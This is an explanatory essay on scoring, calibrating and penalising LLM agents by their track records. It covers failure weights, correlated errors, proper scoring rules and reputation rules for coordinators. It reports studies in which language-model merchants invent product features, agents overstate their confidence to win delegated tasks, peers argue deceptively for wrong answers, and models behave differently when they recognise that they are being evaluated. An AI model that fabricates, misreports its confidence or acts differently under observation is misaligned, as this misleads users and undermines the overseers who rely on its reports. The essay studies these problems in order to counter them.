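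*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when agents are equally good. If seven agents are each right 80% of the time, a failure weight of ω = 3 shrinks their weights equally and doesn't change the outcome of the vote. If they are each right 70% of the time, a plain majority is right 87% of the time, but ω = 3 makes all seven weights negative, so the coordinator has no votes to count.

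A heavier failure weight does less harm when questions have more than two possible answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which applies log-odds voting to language models, adds ln m to each weight, where m is the number of wrong options. When there are many wrong options, agents that err rarely choose the same one, so agreement is stronger evidence. With four options, m is 3, and the added ln 3 exactly cancels the shift from a failure weight of 3. The agents above then have weights of 1.39 and 0.85, instead of the correct 2.48 and 1.95. With either set of weights, the stronger agent outvotes one of the others but not two, and the vote always picks the same answer.

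### When models share their errors

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that log-odds weights minimise errors only if the agents err independently. Language models' errors are often correlated. In the extreme case, the six weaker agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer. With log-odds weights, they are still counted as six agents, so they always win the vote and accuracy drops to 70%. With ω = 3, their answer doesn't affect the result, and accuracy stays at 80%.

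For cases in between, suppose the six agents answer as one on a share λ of questions, are right on 70% of those, and err independently on the rest. The correlation between the errors of any two of them is then λ. If the stronger agent's errors remain independent, the log-odds vote has an accuracy of

0.892 − 0.192 × λ,

which drops below 80% once λ exceeds 0.48.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With λ = 0.39, the log-odds vote in the example would be right 82% of the time, so the harsher rule would be only two percentage points less accurate than the log-odds vote, instead of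 nine.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k models with an average correlation φ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's 72.0% only to 72.2%.

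Models from different companies share errors too, and the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all of this kind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong, so choosing only the best agents may increase shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority on 84.3%.

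No choice of weights helps on questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 5.2%. Any vote or router that passes on one of their answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine this limit, so a coordinator has to measure how often all its agents fail together.

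Shared errors weaken the case against a failure weight in votes, because ignoring the weaker agents then loses less. But a failure weight is a poor remedy for shared errors, because it discounts agents for being less accurate and takes no account of whether they repeat one another. It would keep ten copies of an 80% model and discard an independent 70% one. In the example with λ = 0.39, the best possible vote follows the stronger agent when the other six all disagree with it, and otherwise follows the log-odds weights. It is right 84% of the time, better than either of the other votes, because it treats unanimity among similar models as weak evidence.

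### Caution that fades with evidence

A coordinator that wants to be careful with an agent it has seldom used can score it by a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest success rate that is plausible given the agent's record. A failure weight doesn't express this kind of caution, because it lowers the long-run score by the same amount however much the coordinator learns.

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a program that decides between contradictory entries that agents write to a shared memory. It keeps each agent's plain share of correct entries as one score. For high-stakes decisions it uses a second, more cautious score, the Wilson lower bound. For an observed share m over n tasks, this is

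(m + z²/2n − z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

The table compares three scores for an agent that succeeds on exactly 90% of its tasks.

| Tasks | Symmetric beta | Beta, ω = 3 | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

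After ten tasks, the Wilson bound is the lowest of the three. By a hundred, it is still approaching 0.9 and is well above the score with ω = 3, which cannot exceed 0.75 however much evidence is added.

For a single task, the mean of the beta distribution is the chance of success, even if the record is short. A coordinator should therefore use the mean to weight votes or compare expected gains, since the bound doesn't estimate the success rate. The bound suits decisions that commit the coordinator to many tasks at once, such as giving an agent standing access to a database, where one overestimate could lead to a long series of failures.

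The lower bound is also a bad way to decide which agents to try. After n successes and no failures, it is n / (n + 3.84), so a new agent needs nine straight successes to reach 0.7. If the coordinator gives work only to agents above 0.7, a new agent never gets any work and can't raise its score.

### Agents that never get another chance

The calculations so far assume that the coordinator keeps giving the agent work. If the coordinator stops after a few failures, the record stops growing and a low score from an unlucky start is never corrected. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They show that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are.

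Suppose every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the coordinator permanently stops delegating to any agent whose score drops below that. Under weighted counts, an agent stays eligible as long as it has at least ω times as many successes as failures. A fixed-policy agent that succeeds at each task with probability p will eventually be dropped with probability ω(1 − p)/p, capped at 1.

| Success rate | Share of agents dropped, ω = 1 | Share of agents dropped, ω = 3 |
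|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3% |

With ω = 3, the coordinator permanently drops a third of the agents that succeed 90% of the time, although their long-run score of 0.75 is far above the cut-off. Most are dropped at the start, because a single failure in the first three tasks is enough to drop an agent, and 27% of these agents fail at least once in those tasks.

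The symmetric rule causes the problem too, on a smaller scale. A group of agents that all succeed 90% of the time would end with an average score of about 0.84, because 11% of them would be stuck with scores below 0.5. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that new outcomes correct a score that is too high, because the agent keeps getting work, but an agent whose score is too low gets no work, so its score is never corrected. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the coordinator gives low-scoring agents less work rather than none.

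Solving this requires someone to try options that currently look worse, because a better estimate from the same records isn't enough. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who each choose the option that looks best at the time, based on earlier customers' experience. It proves that the group can fail badly to learn which option is best, for a wide range of ways of estimating the options' quality that stay within confidence intervals.

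One way to let excluded agents return is to let old scores decay. Jlassi and colleagues move an inactive agent's score towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days. A low score never reaches a cut-off of 0.5 this way, but it can reach a slightly lower one. An agent that failed its first task has a score of 0.33 under the symmetric rule and 0.20 with ω = 3. With the same decay and a cut-off of 0.45, it would return after about 52 days under the symmetric rule and 78 days with ω = 3. Denrell and March warn that such leniency has a drawback, because slower or less reliable learning also makes people persist longer with options that really are poor.

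The coordinator can instead give excluded agents an occasional trial on tasks where a failure does little harm. An agent that fails its first task needs one successful trial to get back to 0.5 under the symmetric rule and three with ω = 3. If the coordinator offers it one trial for every 50 tasks it hands out, the agent waits for at least 50 tasks under the symmetric rule and at least 150 with ω = 3.

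## Overconfidence as an error to correct

Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, and a coordinator can use this stated confidence to decide which answers to accept. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident in each of a hundred answers, and 70 are right. Three different faults could explain this result.

The model may be weak at the task, in which case the coordinator should look for a better one. Its confidence may also be miscalibrated, meaning that the stated probability doesn't match the share of right answers. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70%, but no more accurate. Or the model may have information that implies a 70% chance of being right but report 90%, for instance to win the job. A penalty can directly discourage only this last fault, because the others aren't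 deliberate.

An overconfident model may not be trying to mislead, even if it has better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity carries a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, while the confidence they state follows a nearly unrelated signal. A model may therefore state 90% confidence because that number makes little use of the first signal.

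### From 0.9 to 0.7

To correct overconfidence, the coordinator records each answer's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. If 70% of the answers given with a confidence of about 0.9 were right, the coordinator treats every later 0.9 as 0.7.

Twenty answers are enough to detect the problem. If 14 of them are right, the model is very unlikely to be right 90% of the time, because a model that accurate would get 14 or fewer right in only about 1% of samples. The corrected value is still rough, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.20. The margin shrinks to 0.09 with 100 answers and to 0.05 with about 320.

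Most coordinators won't have 320 outcomes at every level of confidence, but they can fit one formula to all levels. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a number T. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.7 are 0.85, so dividing by 2.59 corrects 0.9 to 0.7, and so does subtracting 1.35. At other levels the two formulas give different results, and the coordinator needs outcomes there to see which fits.

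| Stated confidence | Log-odds divided by 2.59 | Log-odds minus 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A failure weight of 3.86 would also subtract 1.35 from the log-odds in the long run. But a weight above 1 can only lower a score, while a correction fitted to outcomes can also raise the confidence of an underconfident model.

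Temperature scaling fails on some very overconfident models, because dividing the log-odds cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. Shen measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The smallest Gemma model was right on 25.5% of the science questions and had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030.

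### How much data a correction needs

Simple recalibration formulas need fewer labelled answers but stop improving sooner. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labelled answers each method needed per group of similar decisions to cut calibration error by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, and two more flexible methods 40 and 80. With 320 answers per group, Platt scaling reached an error of 0.046, while temperature scaling had levelled off at 0.078.

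Two other studies found that small samples help. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates a model's confidence from outside, and about 100 labelled answers cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on subjects that the estimator had never seen. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that models assign to the words they generate, and got large improvements on mathematics problems from 50 examples. Easier problems required more examples because overconfidence shows up in errors, and the models made few errors on those problems. One model was right on 97.2% of an easy problem set, so 50 of its answers would contain only one or two errors.

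Proving that a model is safe to use takes more data than correcting its confidence. For each model and question set, Shen used 200 answers to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was, with 95% certainty, below a set limit. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed with a limit of 20%, and none passed with a limit of 10%. Even the best model, which was wrong on about 8% of the science questions, failed at the 10% limit, because 16 errors in 200 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

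### Fitting the correction by model and task

Models often state similar confidence on easy and hard tasks, although their accuracy on them differs widely. In Shen's tests, every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both question sets. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied the difficulty of a single task. They told 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked for the likely age at death and the chance that this guess would be correct to within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. So the same models needed a downward correction on the hard version and an upward one on the easy version.

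Suppose the code agent reports 90% confidence on every task, and is right on 90% of short scripts and 70% of database migrations. If the coordinator pools equal numbers of both, it will correct 90% to 80%, which is too low for scripts and too high for migrations.

Models also differ on the same task, so knowing the task is not enough to choose the temperature. In the 14 cases where temperature scaling could work, Shen found an average calibration error of 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each model on each task. One model needed a temperature of 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on the misconception questions.

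A correction fitted to one model or set of problems can make calibration worse on another. Ma and colleagues fitted a correction to one model's answers on hard mathematics problems. Applying it to the same model on easier problems raised the calibration error by about 0.2. Using another model's correction on the easier problems raised the error by 0.46 to 0.66, depending on the method.

### Lowering the general score instead

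A coordinator could respond to the code agent's overconfidence on migrations by lowering its general score. After 100 scripts and 100 migrations, the agent has 160 successes and 40 failures, so its score is 0.80 under the symmetric beta rule and 0.57 with ω = 3.

Suppose a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 4, so delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.8. On average, the coordinator gains 0.5 points from each script it delegates and loses 0.5 from each migration. If it corrects the agent's confidence separately for each kind of task, it delegates only the scripts and gains 50 points over the next 100 scripts and 100 migrations. If it believes the stated 90%, it delegates everything, and the losses on migrations cancel the gains on scripts. If it uses a general score of 0.57, it delegates nothing and gains nothing, because the score rules out the scripts as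 well as the migrations, even though the agent's confidence on scripts was accurate.

Shen proves that if a correction always turns higher stated confidence into higher corrected confidence, it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it can't better separate right answers from wrong ones. In Shen's tests, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one between 47% and 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Confidence that carried no information would score 50%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of answers, right or wrong. The corrected confidence of such a model is little more than its success rate on that kind of task, which a symmetric beta score for each kind of task already estimates.

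### Scoring rules that favour the truth

A coordinator that grades stated probabilities needs a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration or false modesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Forecasting tournaments use such rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) mentions Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic rule, and Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score.

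Under the logarithmic rule, a model that states a probability q of being right pays −ln q if it is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a success costs 0.11 and a failure costs 2.30, about 22 times as much. Even so, the rule is proper. If the true chance of success is p, the expected charge is

C(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope is

C′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

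The expected penalty falls as the model's stated confidence q rises toward its accuracy p, and increases as q rises above p, so it is lowest at q = p. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the penalty averages 0.76 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.61 at 0.7.

The unequal penalties for failure and success don't bias a model's reported confidence q, because their effects balance when q matches the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine successes for each failure. If it raises q slightly above 0.9, the penalty for a failure rises nine times as fast as the penalty for a success falls, so the two effects cancel and the model gains nothing by changing its report.

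Treating successes and failures alike doesn't guarantee honest reports either. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome, so it is 1 − q after a success and q after a failure. A model that is right 70% of the time would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for truthfully reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

### What a multiplier on failures does

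Now suppose the coordinator starts with a strictly proper rule and multiplies the charge for every failure by ω. Let A(q) be the original charge for a success and B(q) the original charge for a failure. The expected charge becomes

p A(q) + ω(1 − p) B(q) = (p + ω(1 − p)) × [r A(q) + (1 − r) B(q)],

where r = p / (p + ω(1 − p)).

The expression in square brackets is the expected charge under the original rule for a model whose true chance of success is r. Since that rule is strictly proper, the expression is lowest at q = r. The factor in front doesn't depend on q, so the best report under the new rule is r instead of p. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with ω = 3, the best report is 0.75. The agent's long-run score under weighted counts is also 0.75, because it has the same formula as r.

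A multiplier is therefore a poor way to correct overconfidence, because it requires every model to understate its chances, including those that were already calibrated.

Judging forecasts only by the cases that ended in disaster can favor a forecaster who always predicts too high. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who always added 2.5 to the best available forecast. Across all cases, the biased forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast. But when only outcomes above a high threshold were counted, roughly the top 5%, the biased forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. A coordinator that reviewed only failures would likewise prefer a model that always predicted failure.

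The coordinator can still give important tasks more weight. If it fixes the weight before it sees the outcome and applies it to both charges, the truthful report remains the best one.

### Measured calibration

Recent models are overconfident on average. In a preregistered analysis of six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found that 11 models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Models built to reason at length before answering were better calibrated than the others, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 on the age-at-death questions.

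ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, a strictly proper rule that charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better.

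Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A model can be far more accurate than a guesser and still score worse if it is overconfident. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.40.

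Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A coordinator that assumed all models were overconfident and discounted their claims would make this model's stated confidence less accurate. A correction fitted to outcomes would raise that confidence.

Corrections based on outcomes can greatly reduce calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted corrections to half of a model's answers and tested them on the other half. For a small Llama model on factual questions, Platt scaling cut the error from 0.568 to 0.008. Corrections can also increase the error. On another question set, correcting each range of confidence separately raised the same model's error from 0.176 to 0.232. In Shen's study, Platt scaling slightly raised the error in the best-calibrated case, from 0.023 to 0.033. A coordinator should therefore test a correction on outcomes that it did not use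 for fitting.

### Learning from a peer's record

Agents can also use one another's track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model does this when it sees other models' answers to a question. The model also saw how these peers had answered five earlier questions, without the answers being marked right or wrong.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained small models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles on the final question. A model that relied on the peers' records would now follow the wrong one. But when the peers showed their reasoning, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had mostly been judging the new answers by their content. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

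Epistemic Context Learning makes the model use its peers' record by splitting the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the peers' past answers and writes an assessment of their reliability. In the second, it sees this assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the past answers. In one version, the model ends the first step by naming the most reliable peer, and smaller models receive a reward in training for naming the right one.

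The table shows the accuracy of four models on 90 difficult multiple-choice questions, using this version with the peers' reasoning visible. The ordinary peers, one strong model and three weak ones, all tried to answer correctly. Among the deceptive peers, one was always right and three gave plausible arguments for wrong answers.

| Model | Ordinary peers, no record | Ordinary peers, with record | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, with record |
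|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

The record of past answers helped most against deceptive peers, whose reliability was hard to judge from the answers alone. With ordinary peers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only one question each. The deceptive setting was also unusually favourable because each peer was either always right or always wrong, so even five past answers could tell them apart.

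Since nobody had marked the past answers as right or wrong, a model could recognise a reliable peer only if it could judge those answers itself. A coordinator with checked outcomes could supply the marks. Relying on a peer's record can also reduce accuracy. When the peers' roles were swapped under the new method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%, because it now trusted a peer that had become wrong.

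### When the checks are wrong

All these corrections require the coordinator to know which answers were right. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out that learning trust from outcomes assumes the outcomes are fully reliable. They study agents that instead judge a source by how well it agrees with their own beliefs. In the simulations, some groups of communicating agents became permanently divided because agents came to treat evidence against their belief as a sign of a bad source.

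Some systems for language-model agents have only checks that can be wrong. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model audits each message, and its verdicts feed a beta score that weights good and bad verdicts equally. The auditors and the agents run on the same model, so an auditor may miss errors it would make itself. Even so, when three of five agents gave misleading answers, the system answered 83.0% of questions correctly with the scores and 33.3% without them.

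When a check misses errors, the correction for overconfidence is too small. Suppose a check passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time will then appear to be right 85% of the time, and the coordinator will lower a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.85 instead of 0.7. Extra weight on recorded failures can offset this, as it can when failures go unreported, but the right weight depends on how accurate the model is. It is 3.0 for a model that is right half the time, 2.4 for one that is right 70% of the time and 2.1 for one that is right 90% of the time.

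The coordinator can do better by re-examining a sample of the answers that passed and estimating the share m of wrong answers that the check lets through. As long as the check passes every right answer, the true success rate is

(observed rate − m) / (1 − m).

With an observed rate of 0.85 and m = 0.5, this gives 0.7.

### Confident errors do more harm

Another argument for a heavier penalty is that a confident error can do more damage than a hesitant one, which invites a second look. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that a model may still be useful when it is wrong with low confidence but can be harmful when it is wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues add that among agents, a confident false explanation can win out over a short correct answer.

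This is a good reason to penalise confident errors more heavily, and the logarithmic rule already does. Its penalty for a failure is 0.92 at 60% confidence, 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%. A fixed failure weight penalises an error made at 60% confidence as heavily as one made at 99%.

Once the coordinator treats a stated confidence of 0.9 as 0.7, the overconfidence no longer distorts its own decisions. But the original answer's assured tone and stated confidence can still mislead a person or another agent who reads it. The coordinator should therefore replace the stated figure with the corrected one before passing the answer on, and have someone check the answer first if an error would have serious consequences.

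## Do language models respond to their reputation?

A language model with frozen weights can't learn from losing a job the way the trial-and-error learners described earlier do. Its behaviour can still change if its input includes its score, the update rule or a record of past failures.

Suppose the code agent's score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. If the coordinator keeps the score in its own database and sends the agent only a task description, the agent receives the same text as before, so its chance of success on that task can't have changed. If the coordinator adds a line saying that the agent's rating is 0.6 and that agents below 0.8 get less work, the agent's work may change because the text it receives is different. Notes that an agent keeps between tasks can have the same effect without mentioning a score, for instance if they record that a client left after a rushed job.

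An agent that sees its score may still not respond to it. A penalty deters the agent only if its instructions or training give it a reason to want future work, and if it connects the lost work with what it did.

### Agents with no memory of a sanction

Many agents start each task afresh. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. An agent sanctioned in one round, Johnson notes, may know nothing about it in the next. The proposed sanctions range from a warning through rate limits and suspension to a ban. Johnson expects them to deter agents that have a memory or whose human operators pay attention, and only to limit the damage from other agents. A rate limit, for example, slows an agent down even if the agent doesn't know about it. The system therefore has to enforce every sanction itself, and it also notifies the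 operator when sanctions become severe.

Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions, so it didn't test this argument about design. The argument applies to any agent that receives no information about its past. To contain such an agent, a coordinator needs an accurate estimate of how often it will fail, and weighting failures more heavily doesn't improve that estimate.

Models don't necessarily use the scores they are given. The negotiating agents that Sarker and colleagues studied gained little from other agents' scores until they also had instructions on how to use them, which raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points. The study doesn't test how a model responds to its own score.

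Models can also react to being assessed without seeing a score. OpenAI reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a coordinator's checks are easy to recognise, it may therefore record better conduct than it gets on ordinary work, even if the model's weights are frozen and it has no memory.

### Merchants that invent product features

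*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a reputation penalty more directly. Language models acted as merchants in simulated markets built from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. In each round, a merchant saw its rivals' current listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. It could invent features, for example by calling a product waterproof when it wasn't. Yang and colleagues measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added attributes that the product's full catalogue record didn't support.

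Lying was profitable in these markets because buyers preferred listings with more desirable features. When language models played the buyers, even the least gullible one chose a listing with a single invented feature over the honest version 80% of the time. Telling merchants to be honest did little. Their fabrication rates stayed between 63% and 80% when the prompt also included competitive pressure. Merchants fabricated a negligible amount when their product was distinctive, but far more when rivals sold nearly the same thing.

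The market's operator never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, which come from misled buyers and also, by mistake, from satisfied ones. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints when the seller's reputation is high. Yang and colleagues designed an update rule for these conditions. A seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and after each round

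new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty,

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here ρ sets how fast a reputation recovers, c is the basic severity, D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share the operator forgives. In the experiments, τ was 0.075, which is 1.5 times the 5% of satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. λ was about 3.6, so a complaint above the forgiven share penalized a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as it would penalize one with a reputation of zero. The extra severity makes up for the complaints that trusted sellers avoid.

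### The penalty with and without a note

Yang and colleagues tested whether the penalty changed what merchants wrote by running 30 merchants for six rounds in four versions of the market. They told the merchants to maximise long-run sales and explained that sales depended on a star rating, which each merchant saw every round. They didn't mention that invented features would lower the rating.

In one version, a merchant whose rating fell also received a short note saying that its reputation and sales had fallen because of whatever it had changed in its last listing, and that it should reverse that change. In two other versions, the merchant received a neutral note of similar length at the same points, asking it to review its wording and organisation.

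| Version | Penalty | Note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Baseline |
| B | No | Neutral | Within 0.04 of A |
| C | Yes | Neutral | About the same as B |
| D | Yes | About the loss | 0.17 to 0.62 lower than B |

The reductions in the last row come from notes that stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run after the first loss. Fabrication fell by 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note appeared only in the round after a loss, merchants fabricated less, then resumed once their rating had recovered.

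Version C most closely resembles a coordinator that simply imposes a penalty. Its merchants could see their ratings and sales fall, and their instructions gave them a reason to respond, but they kept lying at about the same rate. In this test, the models were close to fixed-policy agents.

The four versions don't establish that self-interest made merchants honest in version D, as Yang and colleagues conclude from the fact that merchants lied when lying was free and stopped when it lost them sales. Versions C and D differ only in the text of the note, and D's note tells merchants what went wrong and how to fix it. No version sent the note about a loss to merchants who had lost nothing. Yang and colleagues also mention that a note shown in every round made merchants honest where lying was free, so the text can work without a real loss. A simpler explanation is that models follow a specific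 instruction given at the right moment.

Stating the rule in general terms reduced fabrication less than the note did. In another test, the prompt explained in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, merchants then blamed a loss on their own claims in 27% to 69% of cases, but fabrication stayed near 0.5. With the note, it fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

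Models also responded differently to a stated penalty. When Yang and colleagues compared wordings of the honesty instruction, a warning about complaints and penalties cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may work out the cause of a loss without help.

These models were also poor at exploiting the rule when told to. Yang and colleagues told merchants that the operator forgave a few complaints, and instructed them to invent as much as they could while staying just below the limit. The merchants went over the limit, and their reputations collapsed. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were false. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have stayed within the limit and misled only about 2% of buyers.

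### Protection without deterrence

The penalty can protect buyers even if merchants keep lying, because a merchant with a low rating sells less. In Johnson's terms, this is containment. How much the penalty hurts honest merchants depends on how the rule treats mistaken complaints.

Under the symmetric beta rule, honest sellers kept 96% of the sales they would have made without a penalty. The beta rule counts mistaken complaints as failures, so a 5% rate of mistaken complaints brings an honest seller's score to about 0.95. Under a heavy flat penalty on every complaint, honest sellers kept 91% of their sales. The new rule penalizes complaints steeply, but only above an allowance. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when the allowance was removed.

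This works because every honest seller in the simulation had the same rate of mistaken complaints. An honest seller of fragile goods might draw complaints from 10% of buyers, which is 2.5 percentage points above the allowance. With a perfect reputation, each of those points counts 4.6 times, for a penalty of 11.5. A flat rule with the same basic severity would give a penalty of 10, so the seller would at first be worse off under the rule designed to spare honest sellers.

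Yang and colleagues found that their rule gave buyers and honest sellers better combined results than five other rules did. But every merchant in that comparison received the note after a loss, so the results don't show how well any of the rules would deter a merchant who didn't receive it.

### The Confidence Game

Overstated confidence may be an honest misjudgment, unlike an invented feature, which is plainly false. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ruled out this explanation in *The Confidence Game* by telling a model its true chance of success on each task.

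In their game, a user has two tasks, one after the other. For each task, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports high or low confidence to the user. The user either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself, which costs more but always succeeds. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user sees the agent's result only if she delegates. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often its chance of success is high, and she updates her beliefs about both by Bayes' rule.

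Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. A strategic agent would then make false claims, because they would earn a fee without hurting its reputation. The cartel in Green and Porter's model avoids this problem because its firms carry out punishments even when they know that nobody cheated. A coordinator can do the same if it commits to a fixed update rule, but the user in the Confidence Game can't, because she bases each decision on her current beliefs.

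How much the agent should lie depends on how it values the future. Suppose it gives weight w to the current fee and 1 − w to the next one, and a failure would cost it the next fee. A false claim on a task with chance of success q gains w, and loses 1 − w with probability 1 − q. It is profitable if

w / (1 − w) > 1 − q.

In the experiment this threshold was at w = 0.46, or a q of about 0.15. Below the threshold, the theory predicts that the agent will lie on only some of the hard tasks. But if its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, the theory predicts that it will lie on all of them at any w.

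Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place for 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight w. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, which it was likely to complete, and on 56% of hard tasks, which it would probably fail. If half of all tasks are hard, a report of high confidence raises the probability that a task is easy from 50% to only 64%.

The false claims also damage the agent's record. Suppose it succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. If it were honest, it would receive only easy tasks and succeed on 85% of them. Because its false claims also bring it hard tasks, its success rate would fall to about 60%, even though its skill at any given task is the same. Such an agent has a fixed policy in how well it works but is strategic in what it claims.

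### A partial response to reputation

As the theory predicts, the model lied more when the user trusted its honesty and ability more. It also lied more when the current fee mattered more, with a jump of 12 to 16 percentage points at the threshold.

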